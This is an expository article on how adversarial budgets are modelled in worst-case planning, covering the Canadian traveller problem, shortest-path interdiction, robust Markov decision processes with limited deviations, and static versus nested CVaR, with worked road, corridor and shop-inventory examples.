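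Suppose a traveller can take a road of length 1, which may turn out to be closed at its far end, or a road of length 10, which is certain to be open. If she tries the short road first, her worst trip is $1 + 1 + 10 = 12$, which is 1.2 times the shortest open route. If she goes straight to the long road, her trip is always 10, but that is ten times the shortest route when the short road is open. The first strategy has the better worst-case ratio, while the second has the shorter worst-case trip. A tester who reports only that "up to one road may fail" therefore hasn't given enough information to determine which agent is safer.

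### Why k closures can cost 2k + 1

Suppose $k+1$ separate roads, each of length 1, run from start to destination, and the adversary can close $k$ of them, but only at their far ends. A traveller with a deterministic strategy (one without coin tosses) tries the roads in an order that the adversary can work out beforehand, so it closes the first $k$. She walks each of these to the end and back, a distance of $2k$ in total, and then takes the last road. Turning back early wouldn't help, because she can't tell whether a road is closed until she reaches its far end. She travels $2k+1$ in all, while the shortest open route has length 1, so no deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below $2k+1$.

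Demaine and colleagues report that Westphal proved this bound and showed that a simple strategy attains it on every map. In Westphal's reposition algorithm, the traveller follows the shortest route on her map until she finds a closure, returns to the start, crosses out the closed road and tries again. Let $d$ be the length of the shortest open route. That route always stays on her map, so she never sets out on one longer than $d$. Each of at most $k$ failed attempts adds at most $2d$ to her journey, and the final trip adds at most $d$.

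Most drivers who meet a closed road would take the shortest remaining route from where they are, but this greedy strategy can be far worse than going back to the start. Suppose one road of length 1 is certain to be open, but the map shows a slightly shorter route, which the traveller finds closed just before the destination. Going back and taking the certain road would now mean travelling about 2, and the map shows a slightly shorter onward route, which also proves closed at its end. The traveller is now about 3 from the start, so going back and taking the certain road would mean travelling about 4, and again the map shows a slightly shorter onward route. After $k$ closures she is about $2^k - 1$ from the start and still has to go back and take the certain road, so her total is close to $2^{k+1} - 1$. With ten closures that is about 2,047, whereas the reposition algorithm never travels more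 than 21 on a map whose shortest open route has length 1.

### Keeping the order secret

The adversary's attack on the $k+1$ equal roads depends on knowing which road the traveller will try last. If she picks the order at random and the closures are already in place, the open road is equally likely to come anywhere in her order. She meets $k/2$ closed roads on average, each adding 2 to her distance, so the expected total is $k+1$. Westphal proved that no randomised strategy can guarantee an expected ratio below $k+1$.

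That saving requires a committed adversary, which computer scientists call oblivious. An adaptive adversary could wait until she reached the end of a road and then close it. It could do this $k$ times whatever order she drew, which brings the total back to $2k+1$. The two adversaries are equally strong against a deterministic traveller, because the committed one can predict everything the adaptive one would see.

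Whether randomising can achieve $k+1$ on every map is a harder question. Bender (2013), in *Traveling in Canada*, presented a strategy that achieves it when the routes share no junctions except the start and the destination. For example, with two roads of lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, one of which may be closed, the traveller tries the first road with probability $c_2^2/(c_1^2 + c_2^2)$, so that the expected ratio is the same whichever road the adversary closes. For lengths 1 and 2, she tries the shorter road four times in five, and the expected ratio is 1.8.

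*A Survey of Randomized Algorithms for the Canadian Traveller Problem* (Westover, Sheffield and Chang, 2022) describes a flaw in the original strategy when there are more roads. Shiri and Salman found that the strategy's formula works at first for roads of lengths 1, 1, 4 and 6, but gives the road of length 6 a negative probability if the road of length 4 turns out to be closed. Their correction restores the guarantee of $k+1$ by sorting the roads into groups of similar length and working through the groups in turn.

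For maps in general, Demaine and colleagues have a strategy with a ratio of $(1 + \sqrt{2}/2)k + 1$, or about $1.71k + 1$. At each attempt, it randomises among all routes that are at most about 41 percent longer than the shortest. Westover and colleagues knew of no strategy that closes the remaining gap.

### An attacker who moves first, in plain sight

Now suppose the adversary closes its $k$ roads before the trip and the traveller gets a full list. She simply takes the shortest route that is left, so the adversary looks for the set of closures $D$ that solves

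$$\max_{|D| \leq k}\ \min_{P \text{ avoids } D}\ \text{length}(P),$$

where $P$ is a route. Operations researchers know this problem as shortest-path interdiction, particularly from the work of Israeli and Wood. Bar-Noy and Schieber studied it as the k-Vital Edges Problem and called it a "dual" of the Canadian traveller's problem.

On the $k+1$ equal roads, interdiction does no damage. With four closures, the informed traveller goes a distance of 1. The uninformed traveller goes 5 on average if she randomises and the adversary has committed to its closures, and 9 in the worst case if she doesn't randomise. The number of closures is the same in every case, so the differences come entirely from what each side knows.

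Interdiction is therefore a good test of a road network but a poor test of an agent that has to cope with surprises, because any agent that can find the shortest route on a correct map gets the same score. The greedy strategy and the reposition algorithm would tie, although one can do about a hundred times worse than the other when the agent discovers closures on the way.

### How hard it is to find the exact worst case

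Bar-Noy and Schieber proved that choosing the $k$ most damaging roads is NP-hard, even if all roads take the same time to travel. A fast general method for this would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The Canadian traveller's problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time.

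Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved this by turning a logic puzzle into a road map. Two players in the puzzle take turns setting variables to true or false, one trying to make a given formula true and the other trying to make it false. On the map, the traveller makes the first player's choices by picking roads, and the adversary makes the second player's choices by closing them. A traveller who could always find the best strategy could therefore solve the puzzle. They also note that even approximating the best ratio to within a constant factor is PSPACE-complete for a closely related problem, in which each uncertain road has two possible lengths.

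The size of the budget also affects how hard it is to compute the best strategy. For any fixed $k$, Bar-Noy and Schieber could find the strategy with the shortest worst-case travel time in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the map. If up to 2 of 100 uncertain roads may be closed, there are 5,051 possible sets of closures. If up to 50 may be closed, there are more than $10^{29}$. The problem can also be easier when closed roads reopen after a known recovery time. Bar-Noy and Schieber found a fast method for this version, provided that the number of closures has a known limit and the recovery times aren't long compared with the travel times.

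The problem stays hard when probabilities replace the adversary. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that minimising the expected distance is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a hard puzzle. Ceyhan, Charyyev and Zhou (2026), in *Navigation Algorithms for Optimal Pathfinding in the Stochastic Obstacle Scene Problem*, consider a vehicle whose sensor gives each obstacle a probability of being real. They compare practical rules by their average performance in simulations, which indicates what to expect on a typical trip but gives no guarantee for the worst one.

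### Why closures do less damage in a city

The bound of $2k+1$ comes from a map with long roads and no side streets. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026) prove in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* that on a grid without holes whose streets are all the same length, the best competitive ratio grows only with the square root of $k$.

An 11 by 11 grid of junctions, with the start and the destination at opposite corners, illustrates their lower bound. The adversary closes every north-south street except those along the left and right edges, and the last block of every east-west street except one. The traveller has to walk almost to the end of an east-west street to find out whether it is open, and if it is closed, she has to return to the left edge and try another. In the worst case she walks at least 200 blocks, while the shortest open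 route is 20, so the ratio is at least 10. Of the adversary's 100 closures, 90 only stop her from crossing between east-west streets partway. On 101 separate roads, 100 closures would produce a ratio of 201.

A strategy that matches this growth limits how far the traveller may go and doubles the limit at each round, so she doesn't persist in one direction when there is a short way round elsewhere. The greedy strategy doesn't prevent this. In one of Chernyshev and colleagues' examples, the destination is three streets away, and the greedy traveller keeps going up along a row of closures and covers $2k+1$ streets, although there is an open route of five. Xu and colleagues had earlier found a ratio of 3 for the greedy strategy on grids, but only when the closures were few compared with the distance between start and destination.

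So the harm an adversary can do with a budget of 100 closures depends heavily on the map. Chernyshev and colleagues show that the adversary can again force a ratio of nearly $2k$ if the streets have unequal lengths or the grid has large holes.

### An opponent who chooses afresh at every junction

In all of these problems, the damage is limited even if nobody sets a limit, because a closed road stays closed and each uncertain road can surprise the traveller only once. *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) drops that restriction. At each place $x$, the traveller chooses an action $u$, which determines a set $Y(x,u)$ of places where she may end up. An opponent who has seen her choice picks one of them. If she comes back to $x$, the opponent can choose again from the full set.

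If moving from $x$ to $y$ costs $g(x,u,y)$, the lowest cost $J(x)$ that she can guarantee from $x$ satisfies

$$J(x) = \min_{u}\ \max_{y \in Y(x,u)}\ \big[g(x,u,y) + J(y)\big],$$

with $J = 0$ at the destination. This is rectangular uncertainty, so the planner has to keep track of the traveller's location but not of any earlier attacks. When no cost is negative, Bertsekas's method finds the answer in as many rounds as there are places on the map, which is very fast compared with the Canadian traveller's problem. Nikolova and Karger, in *Route Planning under Uncertainty*, make a similar observation about the version with probabilities, which they call "much easier" if each visit to a road draws a new cost for it.

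But the answer exists only if the traveller has a policy that reaches the destination whatever the opponent does. Bertsekas calls such a policy proper. Under a proper policy, the opponent can never return the traveller to a place she has already visited. If it could do so once, it could do so forever, because she would take the same action there and the opponent would have the same choices.

A planner can check for a proper policy by working backwards. It starts with a set containing only the destination, adds every place with an action whose possible results all lie in the set, and repeats this until nothing more can be added. No policy can guarantee arrival from the places left outside the set. Bertsekas offers two ways to handle them. The planner can remove them from the map and solve the problem for the rest, or let the traveller give up anywhere for a penalty larger than the number of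 places times the length of the longest move. With the second option, places with a guaranteed route keep their true route length, and the others get the penalty.

This kind of opponent is realistic in some tasks, but it's a poor model of snow on a road. One of Bertsekas's applications is pursuit, where a team tries to catch someone who moves unpredictably and can make a new choice at every step.

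### Three ways past a push

An agent walks down a corridor three steps long. On the last step, the adversary can push it back to the start instead of letting it reach the goal. Each push wastes three steps, so with $k$ pushes in total the agent arrives within $3(k+1)$ steps. If the adversary has a push available at every step, it uses one on every third step and the agent never arrives. Bertsekas's backward check ends immediately, because the place just before the goal can also lead to the start and so can't join the set.

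Suppose two other agents head for the same goal. The second takes a five-step corridor, where a push on the last step only holds it in place, so it needs at most $5+k$ steps. The third takes a twelve-step detour where pushes have no effect.

| Pushes allowed | Short corridor | Long corridor | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| One in total | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Two in total | 9 | 7 | 12 |
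| Five in total | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| Ten in total | 33 | 15 | 12 |
| One at every step | never arrives | never arrives | 12 |

The per-step test correctly identifies the only agent that is certain to arrive. But it reports total failure for both of the others, so it can't show that two pushes add six steps to one agent's trip and only two to the other's. Adding Bertsekas's option of giving up doesn't help, because both agents would then get the same high penalty. The global test ranks all three, but the ranking depends on $k$, and each agent is the best for some number of pushes.

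The two budgets are hard to match in this task because the run has no fixed length. Each push makes the run longer, and the extra steps give the adversary more pushes. Random pushes have less of this effect. If they hit half of the agent's attempts at the last step, the agent in the short corridor arrives after six steps on average.

Limiting how often the adversary can push can separate the first two agents without limiting the total number of pushes. If the adversary may push at most once in any three consecutive steps, the agent in the short corridor still never arrives, because it needs exactly three steps to get back to the place where the push works. The agent in the long corridor tries again on the next step and arrives after six steps. With at most one push in any four consecutive steps, both agents arrive after six steps.

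## Ordering stock: a bad day every day or a limited number of bad days

In the corridor, each push made the run longer, so a per-step adversary could keep the agent from ever arriving. A shop that orders stock every morning for a 100-day season doesn't have this problem, because the season ends on day 100 whatever goes wrong. The shopkeeper has a forecast of how many customers will come. If she orders too little, she turns people away, and if she orders too much, she pays to store what she can't sell. To plan for the worst case, she has to decide how many days the forecast can be wrong.

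### A bad day every day

A policy that is best for the estimated transition probabilities in a Markov decision process can do badly under the true ones. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed a way to plan for such errors (both journal versions appeared in 2005). For every state $s$ and action $a$, the planner specifies a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of next-state probabilities that the data don't rule out. Whenever the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the adversary picks the most harmful member of this set.

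Let $v_t(s)$ be the most that the agent can guarantee to earn from day $t$ onward, starting in state $s$. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$v_t(s) = \max_a\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r_t(s,a,s') + v_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

The shopkeeper works backwards from the last day. For each stock level she might have that morning, she finds the order with the best worst-case result. She then uses those worst-case results to do the same for the day before, and so on back to the first day.

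This method relies on rectangular uncertainty, which means that today's attack doesn't limit tomorrow's. Iyengar took the name from the economists Epstein and Schneider. Under this assumption, a shop with eight items left has a single worst-case future value, $v_{t+1}(8)$, however it came to have eight. If a rush today made a rush tomorrow impossible, there would be two values, one for each history, but the equation allows only one value for each stock level.

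Ou and Bi prove, using a logic puzzle, that finding the best policy without rectangularity is NP-hard in general. With rectangularity, Nilim and El Ghaoui find that robust planning takes hardly more computing than ordinary planning, at least for the sets they build from data. The extra factor grows only logarithmically with the horizon and the desired accuracy.

But this independence also means the equation takes a minimum for every day, so the adversary can make all 100 days as bad as possible.

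Whether this is too pessimistic depends on why the forecast is wrong. If the shopkeeper expects ten customers on an average day but the true average is twelve, her forecast is wrong all season, and a plan that allows for two or three bad days would not cover that error. Nilim and El Ghaoui had this kind of error in mind. They distinguish an adversary that picks the probabilities once for the whole run from one that may pick again every day. The first fits an estimation error better, but the resulting game seems hard to solve. They therefore build the sets of allowed probabilities from data as if the probabilities never changed, then plan against the second adversary, whose worst-case cost is at least as high. If later costs count for less, the gap between the two worst-case costs shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

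So the per-step model is a reasonable, slightly pessimistic way to plan for a forecast that is always off, but it's much less suitable for one that is right except on a few strange days. Iyengar also warns that it isn't always appropriate to assume the adversary chooses independently at each step, and considers this assumption especially troublesome when the run has no end.

### Counting the bad days

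Mannor and colleagues planned for the few strange days. In their adaptive model, the adversary may depart from the nominal model on at most $D$ days, and both sides know how many departures remain. Let $p^0$ and $r^0$ be the nominal probabilities and rewards, and let $U_s$ be the set of alternatives in state $s$. The guaranteed value now depends on the remaining budget $d$ as well as the state:

$$v_t(s,d) = \max_a\ \min\Big\{\, q_t(s,d,a,p^0,r^0),\ \min_{(p,r)\in U_s} q_t(s,d-1,a,p,r)\Big\},$$

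$$q_t(s,d,a,p,r) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\,|\,s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d).$$

The first entry in the braces is the value of a day on which the adversary does nothing and keeps its $d$ deviations. The second is the value of a day on which it uses one. When $d=0$, only the first entry remains. After the last day, all values are zero.

The planner can again work backwards, because the pair $(s,d)$ contains everything about the past that limits the adversary. The computing time is proportional to $T D |S| |A| (|S| + M)$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $M$ is the work of finding the most harmful member of $U_s$ once. For a shop with room for 20 items and a 100-day season with at most six bad days, the planner computes $100 \times 21 \times 7 = 14{,}700$ values instead of 2,100.

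### The recursion in a small shop

Mannor and colleagues tried the method on a shop where each item costs 5 and sells for 50. Storing $n$ items for a day costs $2n^2$, and turning away $n$ customers costs $7n^2$. The shop holds at most 20 items. On a normal day, the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with an average of ten. On a rush day, 20 customers arrive at once.

We can solve a simpler version of this shop by hand. Exactly ten customers come on a normal day, and the shopkeeper throws away unsold items every evening. An order of 10 then earns $500 - 50 - 200 = 250$ on a normal day. On a rush day it loses 450, because ten customers leave empty-handed and cost her 700. An order of 14 earns only 38 on a normal day but loses just 14 in a rush, the smallest possible worst-case loss for a single day.

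The recursion gives the best order for each combination of days left and rushes left:

| Days left | No more rushes | At most one more | At most two more | A rush possible every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

With ten days to go and one rush still possible, the shopkeeper orders 10 items, as if no rush were coming. An eleventh would cost her 47 on every normal day and save her 136 on the one rush day, so over ten days it would cost more than it saved. Near the end of the season, fewer normal days remain, so extra stock costs less in total and she orders more. If the rush comes early, she goes back to ordering 10 for the rest of the season.

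We can compare the guaranteed profit over ten days with that of two shopkeepers who never change their order:

| Plan | No rush | One rush | Two rushes | A rush every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always order 10 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 1,100 | −4,500 |
| Always order 14 | 380 | 328 | 276 | −140 |
| Best plan for that budget | 2,500 | 1,800 | 1,142 | −140 |

A tester with a per-step budget would recommend always ordering 14. In a season with one rush, this advice costs the shopkeeper almost 1,500. Ordering 14 is the better of the two fixed plans only if at least four of the ten days have a rush.

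Over ten days with at most one rush, counting the rushes adds nothing to the guarantee, because always ordering 10 does as well as the best plan. Over three days with the same limit, the best plan guarantees 235 and always ordering 10 guarantees only 50. Counting helps more when the adversary could still spoil a large part of the remaining run. These figures are not in the published work, and they would differ for a shop with random demand and stock that keeps overnight.

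### If the adversary has to choose beforehand

The committed version, in which the adversary changes the parameters of at most $D$ states for the whole run, is much harder to solve. Mannor and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard when transition probabilities can deviate, even if the alternatives in each state lie on a line between two points. Their proof uses vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network.

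If only the rewards can deviate, however, the committed problem takes polynomial time, provided each state's set of alternatives is simple enough to optimise over. The reason is that a changed reward doesn't affect where the agent goes next. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The most that the adversary can take away in state $s$ is

$$\ell_s(x) = \max_{r \in U_s} \sum_a x(s,a)\,\big[r^0(s,a) - r(s,a)\big],$$

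and it simply spoils the $D$ states with the largest losses. The planner chooses the visit numbers $x$ to maximise the nominal reward minus the sum of these $D$ losses. With $D=1$, this is close to the single demon on the road network, which attacks the link with the greatest exposure.

When transitions can deviate, the losses no longer add up this way. A deviation in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others, so two deviations that do little harm separately may do a lot together. The adversary then has to compare combinations of states.

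Here the planner can easily handle an adversary that reacts to events, although such an adversary usually seems more complicated. Its reactions aren't the only reason, because the agent also sees past deviations only in the adaptive version. The budget differs too. It counts days in the adaptive version but states in the committed one, where one spoiled state can do harm on every visit.

### A hundred days with random rushes

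Mannor and colleagues simulated the full shop, with random demand and stock that carried over to the next day. The shop started empty and ran for 100 days, and any stock left at the end was wasted. A rush had the same probability each day, independently of the other days. They tried three values of this probability and simulated 100,000 runs.

They computed a policy for each of several budgets, from 0 (the nominal policy) to 100 (a possible rush every day), and compared each one with the best policy for a shopkeeper who knows the probability of a rush. The policy for a budget near the expected number of rushes did almost as well as this best policy. The policies for budgets of 0 and 100 both did worse.

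The result supports the idea that adjusting the budget is a useful way to avoid both carelessness and excessive caution. It is weaker evidence about protection against an adversary, because the rushes came at random and the comparison used average results. A policy could do well on this test and still have a poor worst case, or the reverse.

The comparison also favors the method. A shopkeeper who knows the expected number of rushes in 100 days can divide by 100 to get the probability of a rush, and could then compute the informed optimum. Mannor and colleagues point out that their approach needs no information about the distribution. This is true of the recursion, but the budget that worked well in this simulation depended on the rush probability. The method would be more useful if a rough guess at the number of rushes were enough, which could be checked by testing it with wrong guesses.

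### How many bad days to allow

Mannor and colleagues also derived a rule for choosing $D$. Suppose day $t$ deviates with probability $\alpha_t$, independently of the other days. Let $A$ be the sum of these probabilities, so that $A$ is the expected number of deviations, and let $L = \ln(1/\delta)$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of deviations is at most

$$A + \frac{L}{3}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18A}{L}}\right).$$

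If each of 100 days has a 2 percent chance of a deviation, $A$ is 2. For 95 percent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $L$ is about 3.0, so the formula gives about 6.6. The number of deviations must be a whole number, so a budget of six is enough.

The formula slightly overestimates the budget needed. By exact calculation, a budget of five already covers 98 percent of seasons in this example, and a budget of six covers 99.6 percent. For a season ten times as long, 1,000 days, with the same daily risk, the formula gives a budget of about 32, which is only about five times the earlier figure, while a per-step budget would allow 1,000 bad days.

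The rule also gives a larger budget than the simulation would suggest. At 2 percent, the expected number of rushes is two, so a budget near two should do well on average. The formula gives six because it has to cover nearly all seasons. The right $D$ depends on whether the planner wants to do well on average or to cover nearly all seasons.

The chance of more than six rushes depends heavily on whether the days are independent. Suppose the 100 days consist of ten blocks of ten days, and each block has a 2 percent chance of a festival, which causes a rush on all ten days. Each day still has a 2 percent chance of a rush, and the expected number of rushes is still two, but the chance of more than six is now about 18 percent instead of 0.4 percent. When a festival comes, the counter reaches zero after the sixth rush, so the shopkeeper orders for normal days for the last four days of the festival,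 which are all rushes.

A fixed $D$ also causes a problem in runs without an end, because a shopkeeper who has seen $D$ rushes would never prepare for one again. Mannor and colleagues offer a version in which later deviations use less of the budget, just as later rewards count for less. A deviation on day $t$ uses $\beta^{t-1}$ of the budget, where $\beta$ is at most 1. With $\beta = 0.99$ and a budget of 2, an adversary that waits about 390 days can deviate on every day after that, so this global budget eventually becomes a per-step one. The damage stays small because Mannor and colleagues assume that rewards lose weight at least as fast as deviations. In this example, those later days carry at most about 2 percent of the total reward weight.

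### What the shopkeeper must be able to see

The best plan depends on $d$, so the shopkeeper has to recognise a deviation once it has happened. Mannor and colleagues argue that the shopkeeper can do this even without an outside signal like a storm, as long as the event would be very unlikely under the nominal model. In their shop example, many customers might come on a normal day, but this would be rare.

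With an average of ten customers a day, 20 or more come on about one in 290 normal days. Over 100 normal days, there is about a 29 percent chance of at least one such day. A shopkeeper who mistakes it for a rush caused by the adversary will think the adversary has less budget left than it does, and will order too little later. Mannor and colleagues therefore suggest counting every such event as a deviation and allowing the adversary one or two extra deviations.

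This remedy works for rare, large events, but not for a modest rise in average demand from ten customers to twelve, because one day with twelve customers is very weak evidence that the average has changed. To handle deviations of different sizes, Mannor and colleagues let the adversary use fractions of its budget. A day on which the parameters move a quarter of the way to the edge of the allowed set uses a quarter of a deviation. The planner rounds the remaining budget to a grid and solves the recursion approximately. But the shopkeeper would then have to observe the size of each small change, which is even harder than noticing a rush.

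The visibility problem largely disappears for someone who only wants to test an existing policy. Suppose a shop's ordering program bases its orders only on the date and the stock on the shelves. A tester can replace the maximum over orders in the recursion with the order the program places. The calculation then gives the program's exact worst-case value against an adaptive adversary with $D$ deviations. The adversary has to track its remaining budget, but the program doesn't need any information about it. If the program also stores past sales, the tester has to include that record in the state, which can make the calculation much larger.

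### A game with a layer for every deviation

Grand-Clément describes the limited-deviation model as a perfect-information stochastic game, in which two players take turns, each sees everything that has happened, and chance decides some of the moves. The game uses $D+1$ copies of the shop's state space, stacked in layers, and play starts in the top layer. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and then the adversary chooses the probabilities of the next state. If the adversary keeps to the nominal model, play continues in the same layer. If it deviates, play moves down a layer and never comes back up. In the bottom layer, the adversary has no deviations left and must follow the nominal model.

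Within this stack, the uncertainty is rectangular again. The adversary's options depend only on the current position, because the layer already records its past deviations. The standard results for per-step budgets therefore still hold, including for endless runs with discounting. The agent has a best policy that uses only the current state and layer, and the sets of alternatives needn't be convex. A global budget on the number of deviations amounts to a per-step rule on a larger state space, as long as the agent can see which layer it is in.

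The same three researchers generalised this idea in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016). The choices an adversary has revealed in some states may limit its options in others. The uncertainty is k-rectangular if, for any given group of other states, there are never more than $k$ possible sets of remaining options. Ordinary rectangular uncertainty has $k=1$, because past choices never change the options. With at most $D$ deviations, $k$ is $D+1$, because the options depend only on how many deviations remain. The planner adds the current set of options to the state, which makes the state space at most $k$ times as large.

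Adding information to the state can also deal with the festival. If the adversary may start one ten-day festival at any time, the shopkeeper needs to remember only whether it has begun and how many days are left. There are eleven possibilities: it hasn't begun, it has between one and nine days to go, or it is over. She knows in the middle of the festival that more rushes may follow, whereas a shopkeeper who only counts to six would have stopped preparing.

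Other rules quickly require the shopkeeper to track too much. Suppose the adversary first settles on one of several causes of trouble, and each cause allows its own set of deviations. The shopkeeper then has to keep a list of the causes that still fit what she has seen. With three causes there are up to seven possible lists, and with 20 there can be more than a million. Grand-Clément notes that the method assumes a finite run in which no state occurs twice, and that it's unclear how to extend it to endless runs. The method also requires the agent to see the probabilities the adversary chose.

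### Linking states without a budget

A global budget is one way to connect what the adversary does in different states. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, use a different one. They build the transition probabilities in every state from a small number of shared factors:

$$P(s,a) = \sum_i u_{sa}(i)\, w^i.$$

Each factor $w^i$ is a probability distribution over next states, and the weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are fixed and known. The adversary chooses each factor from its own set. In a shop, one factor might describe what happens in bad weather, and it would affect outcomes at every stock level. Goyal and Grand-Clément report that the best policy is easy to compute and needs no randomisation. They call the model significantly less conservative than earlier ones.

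A result in Grand-Clément's 2026 notes complicates this last claim. If the rewards don't depend on the next state, every policy that looks only at the current state has the same worst-case value as it would if the adversary could choose separately for every state and action. The shared factors don't restrain the adversary because its aim in every state is to make next states with low future value more likely, and the same choice of factors does this everywhere. Any reduction in pessimism must therefore come from a narrower range of probabilities within each state.

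With a limit on deviations, by contrast, an adversary that uses one to cause a rush on Monday has one fewer for Friday. This tradeoff reduces pessimism, and it is also why the planner has to count the deviations used.

If rewards do depend on the next state, computing the worst case of even a single fixed policy in the factor model is NP-hard, even with only one factor. The agent may also gain from remembering what has happened. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the adversary fixes the chance $p$ that the next state is the first one. An agent that ignores the past can lose a third of a point per period in the worst case. An agent that sees which state comes up in the second period, and from then on bets that this state is the more common one, loses at most a quarter of a point per period after its first two decisions. If the adversary could choose $p$ afresh in each period,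 that observation would be useless.

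## Measuring the worst tenth of runs or the worst tenth of every step

In the shop example, the adversary could overturn the forecast on a limited number of days. We can also limit an adversary by capping how much more likely it can make bad luck. A standard measure of financial risk contains this kind of budget, although no adversary appears in its definition.

### The average of the worst runs

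Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and a tester runs an agent 1,000 times, she averages the worst 100 results. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible result.

Suppose a run has ten steps, and each step fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The average run has one failure.

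| Failures in the run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 34.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% | 5.7% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of the worst tenth | 0 | 0 | 29.8% | 57.4% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Only 7 percent of runs have three or more failures, so runs with two failures fill the rest of the worst tenth. The worst tenth averages about 2.85 failures. The figures for this ten-step example follow from the binomial distribution and do not appear in the published work.

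### The adversary behind the average

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that CVaR is also a worst-case value. Their adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor of its choice. The new probabilities must still add up to one, so it has to make some outcomes less likely to make others more likely. It also can't make an impossible outcome possible. Let $\delta_t$ be the factor on the outcome that occurs at step $t$, and let $C$ be the total cost of the run. Then

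$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_\delta[C] \quad \text{with} \quad \delta_1 \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \leq \frac{1}{\alpha} \ \text{ on every run.}$$

This follows because the adversary multiplies each run's nominal probability by the product of the factors along it. To do the most harm, the adversary gives the largest allowed product, $1/\alpha$, to the worst runs and zero to the others. The new probabilities must add up to one, so the nominal probabilities of those worst runs add up to $\alpha$, and the expected cost is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$. The adversary can produce any such reweighting of whole runs by choosing the factors at each step.

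With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary therefore has a budget of 10. If a run has two steps that each fail independently with probability 0.1, the worst ten runs in 100 have 1.1 failures on average, because one has two failures and the other nine have one each. The adversary gets the same result by using its whole budget on the first step, which then fails for certain, while the second still fails with probability 0.1.

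With ten steps, this plan would cause only 1.9 failures, so the adversary does better by splitting its budget. One of its best plans starts by raising the chance that the first step fails from 0.1 to 0.285, a factor of 2.85. If the step fails, the adversary has $10/2.85$, or about 3.5, left. If the step succeeds, its budget grows to about 12.6, because the chance of success was multiplied by only 0.79. The budgets in the earlier cases could never grow. But even here, the adversary's expected budget after a step is never more than it had before.

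Taking logarithms turns the limit on the product into a limit on a sum:

$$\log \delta_1 + \log \delta_2 + \dots + \log \delta_T \leq \log \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

This is a global budget, except that some of the terms can be negative. Chow and colleagues compare it to the limit on the number of deviations in Mannor and colleagues' model.

The adversary also has to remember the earlier steps of the run. Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the present and previous states, but their proof lets the product depend on the whole run. If the state records only whether the latest step failed, an adversary without memory can't count failures, so it falls short of the CVaR even in a three-step version of the example.

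The budget limits how much a rare failure can raise the CVaR. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs becomes at most ten times as likely, so a failure with a loss of 100 adds at most 1 to the CVaR. A tester who mainly worries about such failures needs a much smaller $\alpha$.

### A fresh limit at every step

Instead of applying CVaR once to the total, a planner can apply it at each step, working backwards from the end:

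$$V_t(s) = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,c_t + V_{t+1}(s')\,\big],$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the step and $s'$ is the random next state. Researchers call this a nested risk measure, and they call the CVaR of the total a static one. At the last of the ten steps, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of failures, so the value is 1. At the step before, the worst tenth is a failure followed by that 1, for a total of 2. At the first step, the value has reached 10.

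The adversary in the nested measure can multiply an outcome's probability by up to $1/\alpha$ at every step, so the probability of a whole run can grow by a factor of up to $(1/\alpha)^T$. In the example this factor is $10^{10}$, just enough to make a one-in-ten-billion run certain. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami (2012) with showing that nested measures of this kind are equivalent to planning under rectangular uncertainty.

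As with other budgets, which adversary is stronger depends on what the comparison holds fixed:

| What the adversary may do | Expected failures in ten steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Use a factor of up to 1.26 at every step | 1.26 |
| Use factors with a product of up to 10 over the run | 2.85 |
| Use a factor of up to 10 at every step | 10.00 |

In the second row, the factors can also multiply to at most 10 over the run, but the adversary has to spread them evenly. This is the nested measure for the worst 79 percent of every step. To get 2.85 from a nested measure, a tester would have to use the worst 35 percent of every step.

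The gap widens in longer runs. With 100 steps, the worst tenth of runs averages about 15.5 failures, while the nested measure gives 100. The static measure falls from 28.5 to 15.5 percent of the steps because good and bad luck even out over a longer run, but the nested measure stays at 100 percent.

The two measures can also rank agents differently. Suppose a second agent fails on exactly five of its ten steps in every run. The first agent is safer when measured by the worst tenth of runs, with 2.85 failures to the second agent's 5. Measuring the worst tenth of every step reverses the ranking, because the first agent then has 10 failures and the second still has 5, even though the first fails five or more times in only about one run in 600.

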